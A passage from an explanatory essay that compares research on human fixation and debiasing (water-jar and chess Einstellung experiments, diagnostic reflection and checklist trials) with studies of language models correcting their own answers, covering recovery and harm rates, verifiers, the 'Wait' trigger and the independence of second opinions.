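However, the record can only stop a check that the model has already begun. The agent in the website run did not begin one at step 2, when it assumed it had moved into the repository, so such a filter would have had nothing to act on. To catch an error like that, the harness would have to start a check when the agent saw no reason for one.

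## What happens when people re-examine their own work

Even when something external prompts the check, whoever made the error still has to find it, with the same knowledge as before and often the same evidence. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s how well people see past a first idea when they try to. Medical researchers have tested whether training, questions and checklists help doctors do this.

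### Water jars and chessboards

*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. In one problem the jars could hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. People could solve it by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems of this kind, Luchins gave them one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is shorter. Over 80% of participants missed the shorter method, according to *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008).

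Luchins then set a problem that only a shorter method could solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for example, the old method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. Of the people who had practised the old method, 64% failed, and many said the problem had no solution. Only 5% of a group without the practice failed. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps people from finding a better one. Luchins spent years looking for ways to prevent it, but most of the attempts had little effect, according to the abstract of a 1950 paper reproduced by Psychology Software Tools.

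To test whether experts are more flexible than people who have done only a few practice problems, Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they worked. They all saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter.

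Players who did not find the shorter win went on to a second board, identical except that one black bishop had been moved to make the smothered mate impossible. A group of weaker players saw only this second board.

| Players | Strength, in standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move win when both wins were possible | Found it when it was the only win |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
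| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar win was on the board, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, masters about as well as class B players, and candidate masters about as well as class C players. In each case the familiar idea lowered the stronger players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. A player that much weaker than an opponent would almost never win a game. The groups were small (the 18% represents two masters), but a second experiment with other players and positions found a similar loss.

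The second board shows that the players who missed the shorter win knew enough to find it, and differences in effort don't explain why they missed it either. Players who found it typically needed 7 to 10 seconds after they began looking, and those who missed it gave up after 8 or 9. Everyone stopped early because they already had a winning answer, so some of those who missed the shorter win might have found it with a longer search.

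Grandmasters found the shorter, three-move win every time, though Bilalić and McLeod report that they too failed in trickier positions. Bilalić and colleagues also showed both solutions to 12 other strong players and asked them how masters and candidate masters would do. These players badly underestimated the effect, predicting that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter win. People who design a review may underestimate it too.

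### Where the players looked

The players said they were searching for an alternative, but a verbal report cannot show where someone's attention is. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up in which a camera tracked the eyes of candidate masters. While these players believed they were looking for a shorter win, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. They spent little time looking at the squares they needed for the shorter win, and none of them found it.

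Bilalić and colleagues explain this as a loop. When a position looks familiar, the player's knowledge of how to handle it directs attention to the features that fit. The player then notices mostly what supports the first idea, so the idea seems more certain. To the player, none of this feels like bias. When the researchers revealed the missed win, one player refused to believe that it had been on the first board: "It is a different problem; it must be."

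The first idea also slowed players down after it had stopped working. Players who had already seen the first board took an average of 78 seconds to find the win on the second, while a comparable group who saw only the second board took 37.

These results are discouraging for self-review, since the players were skilled, willing and told to look for something better. But their first answer did force checkmate, though more slowly than necessary, so it was not an error, and nothing on the board showed that it was wrong.

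Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested how chess players respond when a familiar move is bad. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices four positions, each resembling a well-known checkmate that one of Black's pieces prevented. In the first position, the familiar move did not win but still improved White's game, and eight players in each group chose it over a better move elsewhere. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it. In those three positions, players also gradually looked away from the area of the familiar move, whereas those who chose the familiar move in the first position had not.

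Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunders gave the players feedback. A player who works through the opponent's replies will see that the move loses the queen, and so has a reason to look for another. The experiment had only one position with a good familiar move, and it always came first, so other differences between the positions may have contributed. Still, the result is consistent with the view that fixation is strongest when the first idea seems to be working.

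A partly successful idea can also hide a mistake. Of the 16 players who chose the familiar move in the first position, six had failed to rule out checkmate, though it was impossible. The move left White better off, so nothing prompted them to recheck whether checkmate was possible. The faulty date pattern in the regex-log task went uncorrected for the same reason.

### Warning people about bias

Doctors face the same difficulty when a first diagnosis explains most of a patient's symptoms. One proposed remedy is to teach them about such biases so that they learn to distrust easy answers. Another is to give them rules for interrupting their own thinking, called cognitive forcing strategies, such as always looking for a second diagnosis after finding the first.

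In one trial, 145 medical students were trained in these strategies during a four-week emergency medicine rotation, and 46 others were not. At the end, all of them worked through cases on a computer. Two cases had a second diagnosis that is easy to miss once the first is found, and 54% of the trained students found it, compared with 48% of the others. Two cases had an uncommon diagnosis, which 45% of each group found. Another two had no second diagnosis, yet 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported one. These differences could easily be due to chance. With only 46 students in the comparison group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but its results give little reason to expect a large one.

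Those students had to remember to apply what they had learned. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested an on-screen checklist that participants had to complete after each case, so they didn't have to remember to use it. The checklist, SLOW, had four prompts: whether they were *sure*, what to *look* for or what was *lacking*, what the *opposite* conclusion would be, and what the *worst* case was. Each of the ten cases was designed to trigger a particular bias. Students and doctors with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, and those without it got 3.1.

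The trial was smaller than O'Sullivan and Schofield had planned. About 300 people started, but only 76 gave usable answers. Even so, the data are compatible with a gain of at most about half a case in ten, and the researchers had hoped for one. People with the checklist took hardly any longer than people without it, so some may have clicked through the prompts without thinking.

O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 students and doctors, most of whom used the prompts while thinking aloud. They liked the prompts and felt more accurate and thoughtful when using them. Some of their treatment plans became safer because the plans allowed for the possibility of being wrong, but the participants rarely changed an answer once they had given it. People's sense that they have re-examined their work is therefore poor evidence that they did so effectively, as were the chess players' reports.

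Some warnings have worked. In one experiment, just telling doctors that senior colleagues had found the cases difficult improved their accuracy. In a Malaysian study described in *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, students who had learned about biases did better than others on five cases that contained them. But the study had only 40 students, and *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* classes it as quasi-experimental, which means that students were not assigned to the training purely at random.

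The most recent pooled estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students in medicine and other subjects, with 10,941 participants. The training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, so the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its design. Swaryandini and colleagues also question how far the benefit extends beyond the kinds of task used in the classroom, and the errors that doctors or agents make may not resemble those tasks.

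### Asking for the opposite

A more specific instruction is to "consider the opposite". Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it in 1984 on students with strong views for or against the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Students normally find fault with the study they disagree with and become more convinced of their original view. Asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no difference, but it helped to ask them to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

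The instruction to be fair and the instruction to imagine the opposite result had the same aim, but only the second gave the students a specific task. People who want to be fair generally think they already are, so asking them to be fair changes nothing. Imagining the opposite result gives them a second judgement to compare with the first.

Considering the opposite corrects how people weigh the evidence in front of them. The opposite conclusion was obvious in a debate with two sides, but a diagnosis has no single opposite. A doctor who doubts that a patient has pneumonia still has to think of another illness. SLOW included an "opposite" prompt alongside three others, so the trial did not isolate its effect.

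Silvia Mamede and colleagues adapted the idea to diagnosis in a procedure called deliberate reflection, described in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*. The doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected but are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each, before ranking them and choosing. The search for absent findings is the most unusual part, because a person following a first idea has little reason to notice what is missing.

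Guided reflection has a better record than warnings about bias. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) pooled studies of it and found an average gain of 0.38 standard deviations. However, two of the studies with large gains also gave doctors new clinical information during the reflection, so the extra facts may explain much of the improvement. In one experiment, reflection helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. Residents may already have got the simple cases right, while students may have lacked the knowledge to solve the complex ones.

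In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), Lambe, Hevey and Kelly tested guided reflection, which they had rated the most consistently successful method in an earlier review. They tested it on 186 students with four written cases. One group gave only a first impression. The other two followed the reflection steps and were told to think of either two or six alternatives. The final diagnosis was right in 47% of cases without reflection, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six.

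The students who reflected changed 70 diagnoses. They corrected 30 wrong ones (a recovery rate of roughly 14%) and changed 40 right ones to wrong ones (a harm rate of roughly 20%). By the break-even rule, this kind of reflection would help only if more than about 60% of first diagnoses were wrong. In this study, a little over half were.

The students included the correct diagnosis among their answers in 70% to 72% of cases but chose it in only 41% or 42%. Asking for six alternatives made almost no difference, partly because students in that group came up with only three on average. Lambe and colleagues had also worried that struggling to think of alternatives might convince people that their first idea must be right, but confidence changed by about the same small amount in both groups.

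So these students mostly had trouble choosing among the candidates. They had no new evidence to tell them apart, and their first impression had just influenced how they read the case. Lambe and colleagues suggest another explanation, that students reason carefully from the start and have less to gain from reflection than experienced doctors do.

### Supplying the alternatives

A prompt can name alternatives instead of asking people to think of them. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student watched short videos of six patients who were short of breath, ordered tests from a menu of 30, and made a diagnosis for each patient. One group only had to give a final answer. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A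 third group had to do the same, but was also given a list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness, which included the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients. The students knew that the list might be incomplete.

| What the students had | Right diagnosis among those they wrote down | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence, from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | not recorded | 49% | 59 |
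| Instruction to list and rank alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 |
| Instruction and a list without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 |
| Instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 |

Only the list that contained the right diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. The differences among the other three conditions could be due to chance. Likewise, in an earlier study, a checklist of general questions such as "Did I consider the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking?" had no significant benefit, while a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case at hand improved accuracy.

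The list also raised the students' confidence. After Kämmer and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the cases and the correctness of the final answer, the increase was similar whether or not the list included the right answer. A student who works through 17 possibilities naturally feels thorough. If the right one is missing, the student may be more confident in a wrong answer after spending over a minute longer on the case.

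Even a quite incomplete list would probably be worth having for cases like these. If the list contains the right diagnosis in a share *q* of cases, the expected accuracy is 0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*). That exceeds the 49% accuracy of students without help when *q* is above about 19%, and the 53% accuracy of students who made their own list when *q* is above about 31%. These thresholds are rough because the 43% figure is uncertain.

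The Berlin students had the list from the beginning, so the experiment does not show whether it would have helped them after they had settled on a wrong answer. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), which pooled 29 studies of checklists, reflection and similar aids that doctors could use at work, also gives less support to specific prompts than these two experiments do. Without three studies in which participants had practised with the tool, the average gain was 0.20 standard deviations, and the analysis found no factor that predicted a larger gain. The case for specific prompts therefore rests mainly on direct comparisons within a few small experiments.

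### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

In a review written with colleagues elsewhere, the McMaster researchers who let residents revise any diagnosis argue that bias is an overrated cause of wrong diagnoses and that missing knowledge is an important one. This would explain why warnings do so little. If bias were the main cause, doctors should make more errors when hurried, and fewer when they slow down or are trained to recognise biases. If the main cause is missing knowledge, more experienced doctors should make fewer errors, and speed should matter little.

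Most of the evidence reviewed fits the second set of predictions. Senior residents usually do better than junior ones. In three experiments, doctors told to be careful and thorough were no more accurate than those told to be quick, although severe time pressure did harm novices' performance in a fourth. Three studies of teaching doctors or students to recognise biases found no improvement in diagnosis.

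The McMaster researchers also question whether anyone can reliably identify a bias after the fact. A well-known review of 100 diagnostic errors linked about 68% of them to biased thinking. But in a later experiment, experts who read accounts of doctors' reasoning hardly agreed on which biases were present. They also found twice as many biases when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same.

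Ginsburg (2025) takes the opposite view in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, which teaches new emergency doctors that medical errors come largely from faulty thinking, not lack of knowledge. O'Sullivan and Schofield also point out that their cases needed no advanced knowledge, yet senior doctors made the same mistakes as students. Their argument is only partly convincing, because only one participant correctly answered the case that tested whether people take account of how common a disease is, and knowing how to use that information is itself a kind of knowledge.

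The chess experiments are a better reply because they separate the two causes. When the researchers moved one bishop, players who had missed the win found it, so they must have had the knowledge. Similarly, radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often miss a second, but according to Bilalić and McLeod they see it right away when it appears alone. Both results show that people can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, but not how often this happens in ordinary practice, since the researchers chose the positions and images.

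The success of the Berlin checklist does not clearly favour either side. The list supplied content that the general instruction did not, which suggests that knowledge made the difference. But it gave only the names of diseases, not how to recognise them, so the students must already have known enough to match them to the patient. Without the list, they had not thought of those diseases or had not given them enough weight. A list also turns an open question into a choice between options, which is easier even for someone who knows little.

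The McMaster researchers accept that both causes probably contribute and that existing studies cannot show how they interact. The cause affects what a second look can achieve. Someone who is ignoring something they know may need only a hint, but someone who doesn't know it needs the information itself or a different reviewer.

### What a useful prompt contains

The most helpful prompts gave people something to consider that their first idea would not have led them to. In chess, this was a line of play that visibly lost; in the Berlin experiment, the name of a disease; and in the death penalty study, an imagined result that contradicted the real one. Prompts like "Be careful" and "Are you sure?" add nothing new to consider, so people respond using the same selection of evidence that led to the error.

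Naming an alternative is not enough if the person can't tell whether it is better. The students in Lambe and colleagues' study often wrote down the right diagnosis but didn't choose it. A prompt should therefore also point to evidence that would distinguish the candidates, such as a finding that the first diagnosis predicts but the patient may not have. This should preferably be evidence the person has not yet looked at, because a new test result may help more than rereading the old ones.

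Such prompts require somebody to anticipate the error. That is feasible for breathlessness, where most of the likely causes can be listed on a page, but much harder for an unfamiliar problem. For the same reason, a scheduled reminder is less useful when nobody knows what has gone wrong. A general reminder might not have helped the agent in the website run, but a rule that made it print its current location after every change of directory would have shown it the name of the wrong directory.

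## What happens when language models re-examine their own work

The same experiment is easier to run on language models. Researchers get an answer from a model, tell it to review that answer without giving it anything new, and count what changes. They can use thousands of questions with known answers, which lets them measure recovery and harm more precisely than the medical trials did. Self-review did poorly in the 2023 experiments, but newer models have reversed some of those results.

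### Reviews that add no information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer, and answer again with the criticism in view. They did this for up to two rounds, with no tool or outside reviewer. Earlier experiments had reported large gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Once a model was right, nobody asked it to reconsider, so it could not spoil a right answer. The table shows accuracy with and without that help:

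| Model and questions | First answer | Review that stops at the right answer | Two rounds of review without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, multiple-choice common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time. Its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Review lowered its accuracy much more on the common-sense questions, probably because several of the wrong options were plausible and being asked to review its answer led it to pick another. Rewording the request did not solve the problem. With three different review prompts, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 88% and 91% on the arithmetic after one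 round, compared with 91.5% for its first answers.

Some other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, a model had to write text using every word on a list, and the review prompt explained this requirement better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

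The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* examined research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct their best first answers on general tasks. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, when developers had trained them for it on a large amount of data, or when answers were unusually easy to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. The survey concluded that models could usually use reliable feedback to revise an answer but had trouble producing it themselves.

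### Where the benefit came from

If a second answer is better than the first, the review may have found the mistake, or the model may just have had another try. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by removing parts of the review one at a time. They used GPT-4 and tasks in which a simple program can check any solution:

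- In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it must plan a series of moves that rearranges a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure, but its actions have misleading names.

In the self-critique version, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a sound verifier, a program that always judges a solution correctly, replaced GPT-4 as the judge. It either said only that the solution was wrong or also named the first error. In the barest version, GPT-4 received the original question again each time, with no criticism and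 no record of its failed attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. These are the percentages solved out of 100 problems per task:

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier says "wrong" | Verifier names the first error | Same question up to 15 times, with verifier | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
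| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Self-critique failed mainly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct solutions. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. After rejecting a correct answer, it usually produced worse ones. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

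GPT-4 kept most of the gain from the verifier when it was simply asked the same question again, even though it learned nothing between attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per attempt, it would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 54% of the time. GPT-4 reached only 28% in Game of 24, presumably because some puzzles were far harder for it than others, but this was still more than five times its score with one attempt.

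The verifier was essential for recognising correct answers. With 15 attempts at each Game of 24 puzzle, using the verifier to pick an answer solved 28 puzzles, while choosing the most common answer solved only six.

Blocksworld is an exception, because naming the first error raised the success rate to 87%, compared with 68% for asking again and 72% when Stechly and colleagues allowed 25 attempts. Their conclusion that the content of criticism matters less than earlier work had claimed is true of the other tasks but understates its value here. Pointing out an impossible move in a plan shows the model where to start repairing it, but telling the model that an arithmetic expression equals 12 does little to help it find one that equals 24.

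Few agents have a verifier like this. A coding agent's tests cover only part of what the user wants, and the agent cannot freely repeat an action such as sending an email. Still, the result means that studies of reviews should compare the reviewed answer with a second attempt that had no review. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the message that verification had failed was much like the verifier's "wrong", because it identified which work needed another attempt without explaining the fault.

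### The same error in the user's text

A model may also fail to correct an error in its own reply that it could recognise in a user's message. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error in each place. In Tsui's example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already contains "The answer is 3", as if the model had written it. The model can continue from there, but it ends its reply without correcting the error. When the wrong answer is in the user's message instead, the model points out that the sum is 2.

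Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A language model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A fall from 80% to 40%, for example, is a blind spot of 50%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in mathematical solutions. The models could often correct these errors when the user made them, so lack of knowledge does not explain the gap.

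Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, about the same as with its reasoning mode on.

"Wait" gives the model no information about where the error is, or even whether there is one. It probably works because a language model continues text in the way its training makes likely, which is to stop after a confident answer but to reconsider after "Wait". Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while typical answers in two large collections written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 such words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

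So a trigger that adds no information can help when a model is able to correct an error but doesn't. This may be how the completion gate helped MiniMax-M2.5 find the fault in its date pattern. But every answer in Tsui's experiment contained an error, so the experiment could not show whether "Wait" also makes models change correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues' prompts were almost as uninformative, and they lowered accuracy on questions that the models had mostly answered correctly. Tsui's results therefore don't justify adding "Wait" to every answer without first measuring the harm rate.

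The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui placed in the models' replies, so it does not show how often models miss errors of their own. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch, because they may have failed to use what they knew on some of the others, wherever the error appeared. Moving an error to the user's message also changes more than its apparent author, because a user's message invites a reply, while a model's own answer may look finished.

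Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in these tests, and some do slightly better with errors in their own text. They often begin with "Wait" without anyone adding it. So a reminder to think again may add less for an agent built on such a model than it did in 2023.

### Newer models under review

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the basic experiment with five newer models. One task, SAT, gives the model a logical formula and asks it to make each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. BBEH contains difficult reasoning problems, and HLE contains expert-level questions in many subjects. Stav and colleagues counted changes in each direction, which give these recovery and harm rates:

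| Model | Task | First answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 76% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE, multiple choice | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, multiple choice | 84% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, multiple choice | 34% | 16% | 27% |

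In one of the worst early failures, in 2023, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring of a network, although it could have checked the connections one by one. In the SAT tests, the newer models checked a similar list of conditions and almost never made a correct solution wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing with trying again, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt. But Claude Haiku kept all its correct solutions when it reviewed them, and it would probably have lost some by starting from scratch.

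On HLE, where answers are hard to check, Claude Haiku still abandoned most of its few correct answers. Its score rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it changed so many answers, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, that it was probably guessing again. On BBEH, reviews helped more with the kinds of problem whose answers were easier to verify.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, some of them older, on arithmetic, questions about causes, and yes-or-no questions about a text. Having the models review every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations, including 20 of 28 for the yes-or-no questions. On those questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. At those rates, review helps only if more than about 13% of the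 first answers are wrong, and fewer than 11% were.

The wording of the review instruction also affected the balance between corrected and spoiled answers. Tianzhu Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same yes-or-no answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. When the instructions encouraged changing an answer more strongly, models corrected more wrong answers but spoiled even more right ones.

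Stronger models have fewer errors to correct, and those that remain may be harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three older models. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7% of its errors on review, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model corrected 29.1%. When asked to detect its errors, the Claude model had identified only 10.1% of them, so it must have corrected many without recognising them as errors. This also suggests that some apparent self-correction is only a second attempt at the problem.

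### Tests of fixation in models

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 medical questions to make a wrong answer tempting, which none of these experiments was designed to do. Their paper, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, tests for the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. In one question, a patient taking blood thinners is unusually drowsy, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a scan. But this patient has no brain, so the right choice is to gather more information. When another question described an unreliable blood pressure reading, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring again on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

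The best four models in that study, all from 2024 or early 2025, got between 48% and 52% of the questions right, while five physicians averaged 66%. Shidara, Prem and colleagues later gave the same questions to newer reasoning models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (2026). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and three other models also did about as well as the physicians or better. Kim and colleagues had made the questions public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. But another experiment also found that reasoning models depend less on familiar answers. When researchers replaced the right option in medical questions with "none of the other answers", accuracy fell by 36.8 points for GPT-4o and 8.8 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns,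 study finds*.

A larger test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gave a worse result. It used 5,383 pairs of almost identical cases, in which a few findings in the second case pointed to a different disease. The test measured how often a model that had diagnosed the first case correctly then wrongly gave the same diagnosis for the second. GPT-5 did this 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. In over a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning did not mention the decisive findings.

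The two tests may give different results because they require different skills. A missing brain rules out a brain haemorrhage, and a model that reasons step by step can deduce this. In *MedEinst*, the altered findings only favour one similar disease over another, so the model has to give them enough weight. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely, and even GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of the unaltered cases correctly. Some of the repeated diagnoses may therefore reflect difficulty telling the diseases apart, rather than an inability to abandon a familiar answer.

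These medical tests measure habits that come from training, not whether an agent sticks to a wrong course within a run, which is closer to fixation as Woods and Cook define it. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested this by giving agents three groups of scheduling tools described as doing the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice at set points in a 90-turn run. The agents could detect a change only from whether their calls succeeded or failed.

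In one change, the reliable group was replaced by one that had never been reliable before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then failed to use the new group in 57% of turns, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 usually called several groups at once, which wasted calls but completed 87% of the tasks after that change. DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to keep whichever group it had settled on early until the end of the run.

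Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always included the new reliable group in their calls after the reliable group changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still left it out in 52% of turns, and MiMo-V2.5 left it out in 44%, up from 34% before. The weaker models may not have followed the rule consistently over a long run. For them, software that enforces the switch may work better than an instruction.

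### How far the comparison with people goes

Language models, like the people in the human experiments, often gain little from a second look without new evidence. The medical students who reflected on written cases had a higher harm rate than recovery rate, and so did Claude Haiku on multiple-choice reasoning problems. People and models both do better when something shows them where they are wrong, such as a chess move that loses the queen or a verifier that identifies an impossible step. In both Tsui's experiment and the chess experiment in which the researchers moved a bishop, a small change to the problem revealed an unused ability.

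But models respond differently from doctors when asked to reconsider. The McMaster residents changed only 8% of their diagnoses. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku changed its clue in a word game in about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its score fell. A model may treat the request as a sign that its answer was wrong, which would also explain why forceful instructions did more damage in Tianzhu Zhang's experiment. A prompt for doctors may need to create doubt, while a prompt for a model may need to make clear that it can keep its answer.

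The effect of "Wait" also differs from what the human results would predict. General warnings did little for doctors, who presumably already knew that they could be wrong. The models in Tsui's experiment could correct themselves, but their training data contained few examples of anyone doing so partway through an answer. That shortage explains why the models seemed reluctant to admit mistakes, without assuming that they were proud.

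The other large difference is that a model can be given the original question in a new conversation, with no memory of its first answer. The chess players could not forget the familiar checkmate, and it slowed them down even after it had stopped working. Starting again can matter a great deal because text in a model's context influences what it writes next. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies data for training AI models, tested six models on a photograph of a skin condition with a misleading story about the patient. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, chose a treatment for Lyme disease every time. When the models saw only the photograph, they chose the right treatment in 21 of 30 runs. The test used only one question, but it shows that a few sentences can strongly influence several models.

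Starting a new conversation removes only what was in the context. The models in *MedEinst* had not given a diagnosis before they read the altered case, and they still often gave the familiar one. If an error comes from a habit learned in training, the same model may repeat it in every new conversation.

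## How independent a second opinion has to be

To make a second opinion more independent, developers can take several samples, start a new conversation, ask a different model, or let a reviewer run tests of its own. Each option removes some reasons for repeating an error and leaves others in place:

| Second opinion | What it removes | What the two opinions still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same context | Almost nothing | The record of the work, the evidence, and the model's habits and knowledge |
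| Several samples from one model | Chance variation between answers | The wording of the question and the model's habits and knowledge |
| The same model in a fresh context | The record of the work, including its mistakes | The model's habits and knowledge |
| A different model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors common to many models |
| A reviewer that runs its own tests | Reliance on the first agent's evidence | Any assumption that also shapes the choice of tests |

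The order is rough because a developer can combine these options. For example, a reviewer that uses the same model can run its own tests, and one that uses a different model can review without running any.

### Which errors a vote removes

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, works well against errors that vary from sample to sample. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and five samples are independent of each other. The majority is right if at least three samples are, which has a probability of

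10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

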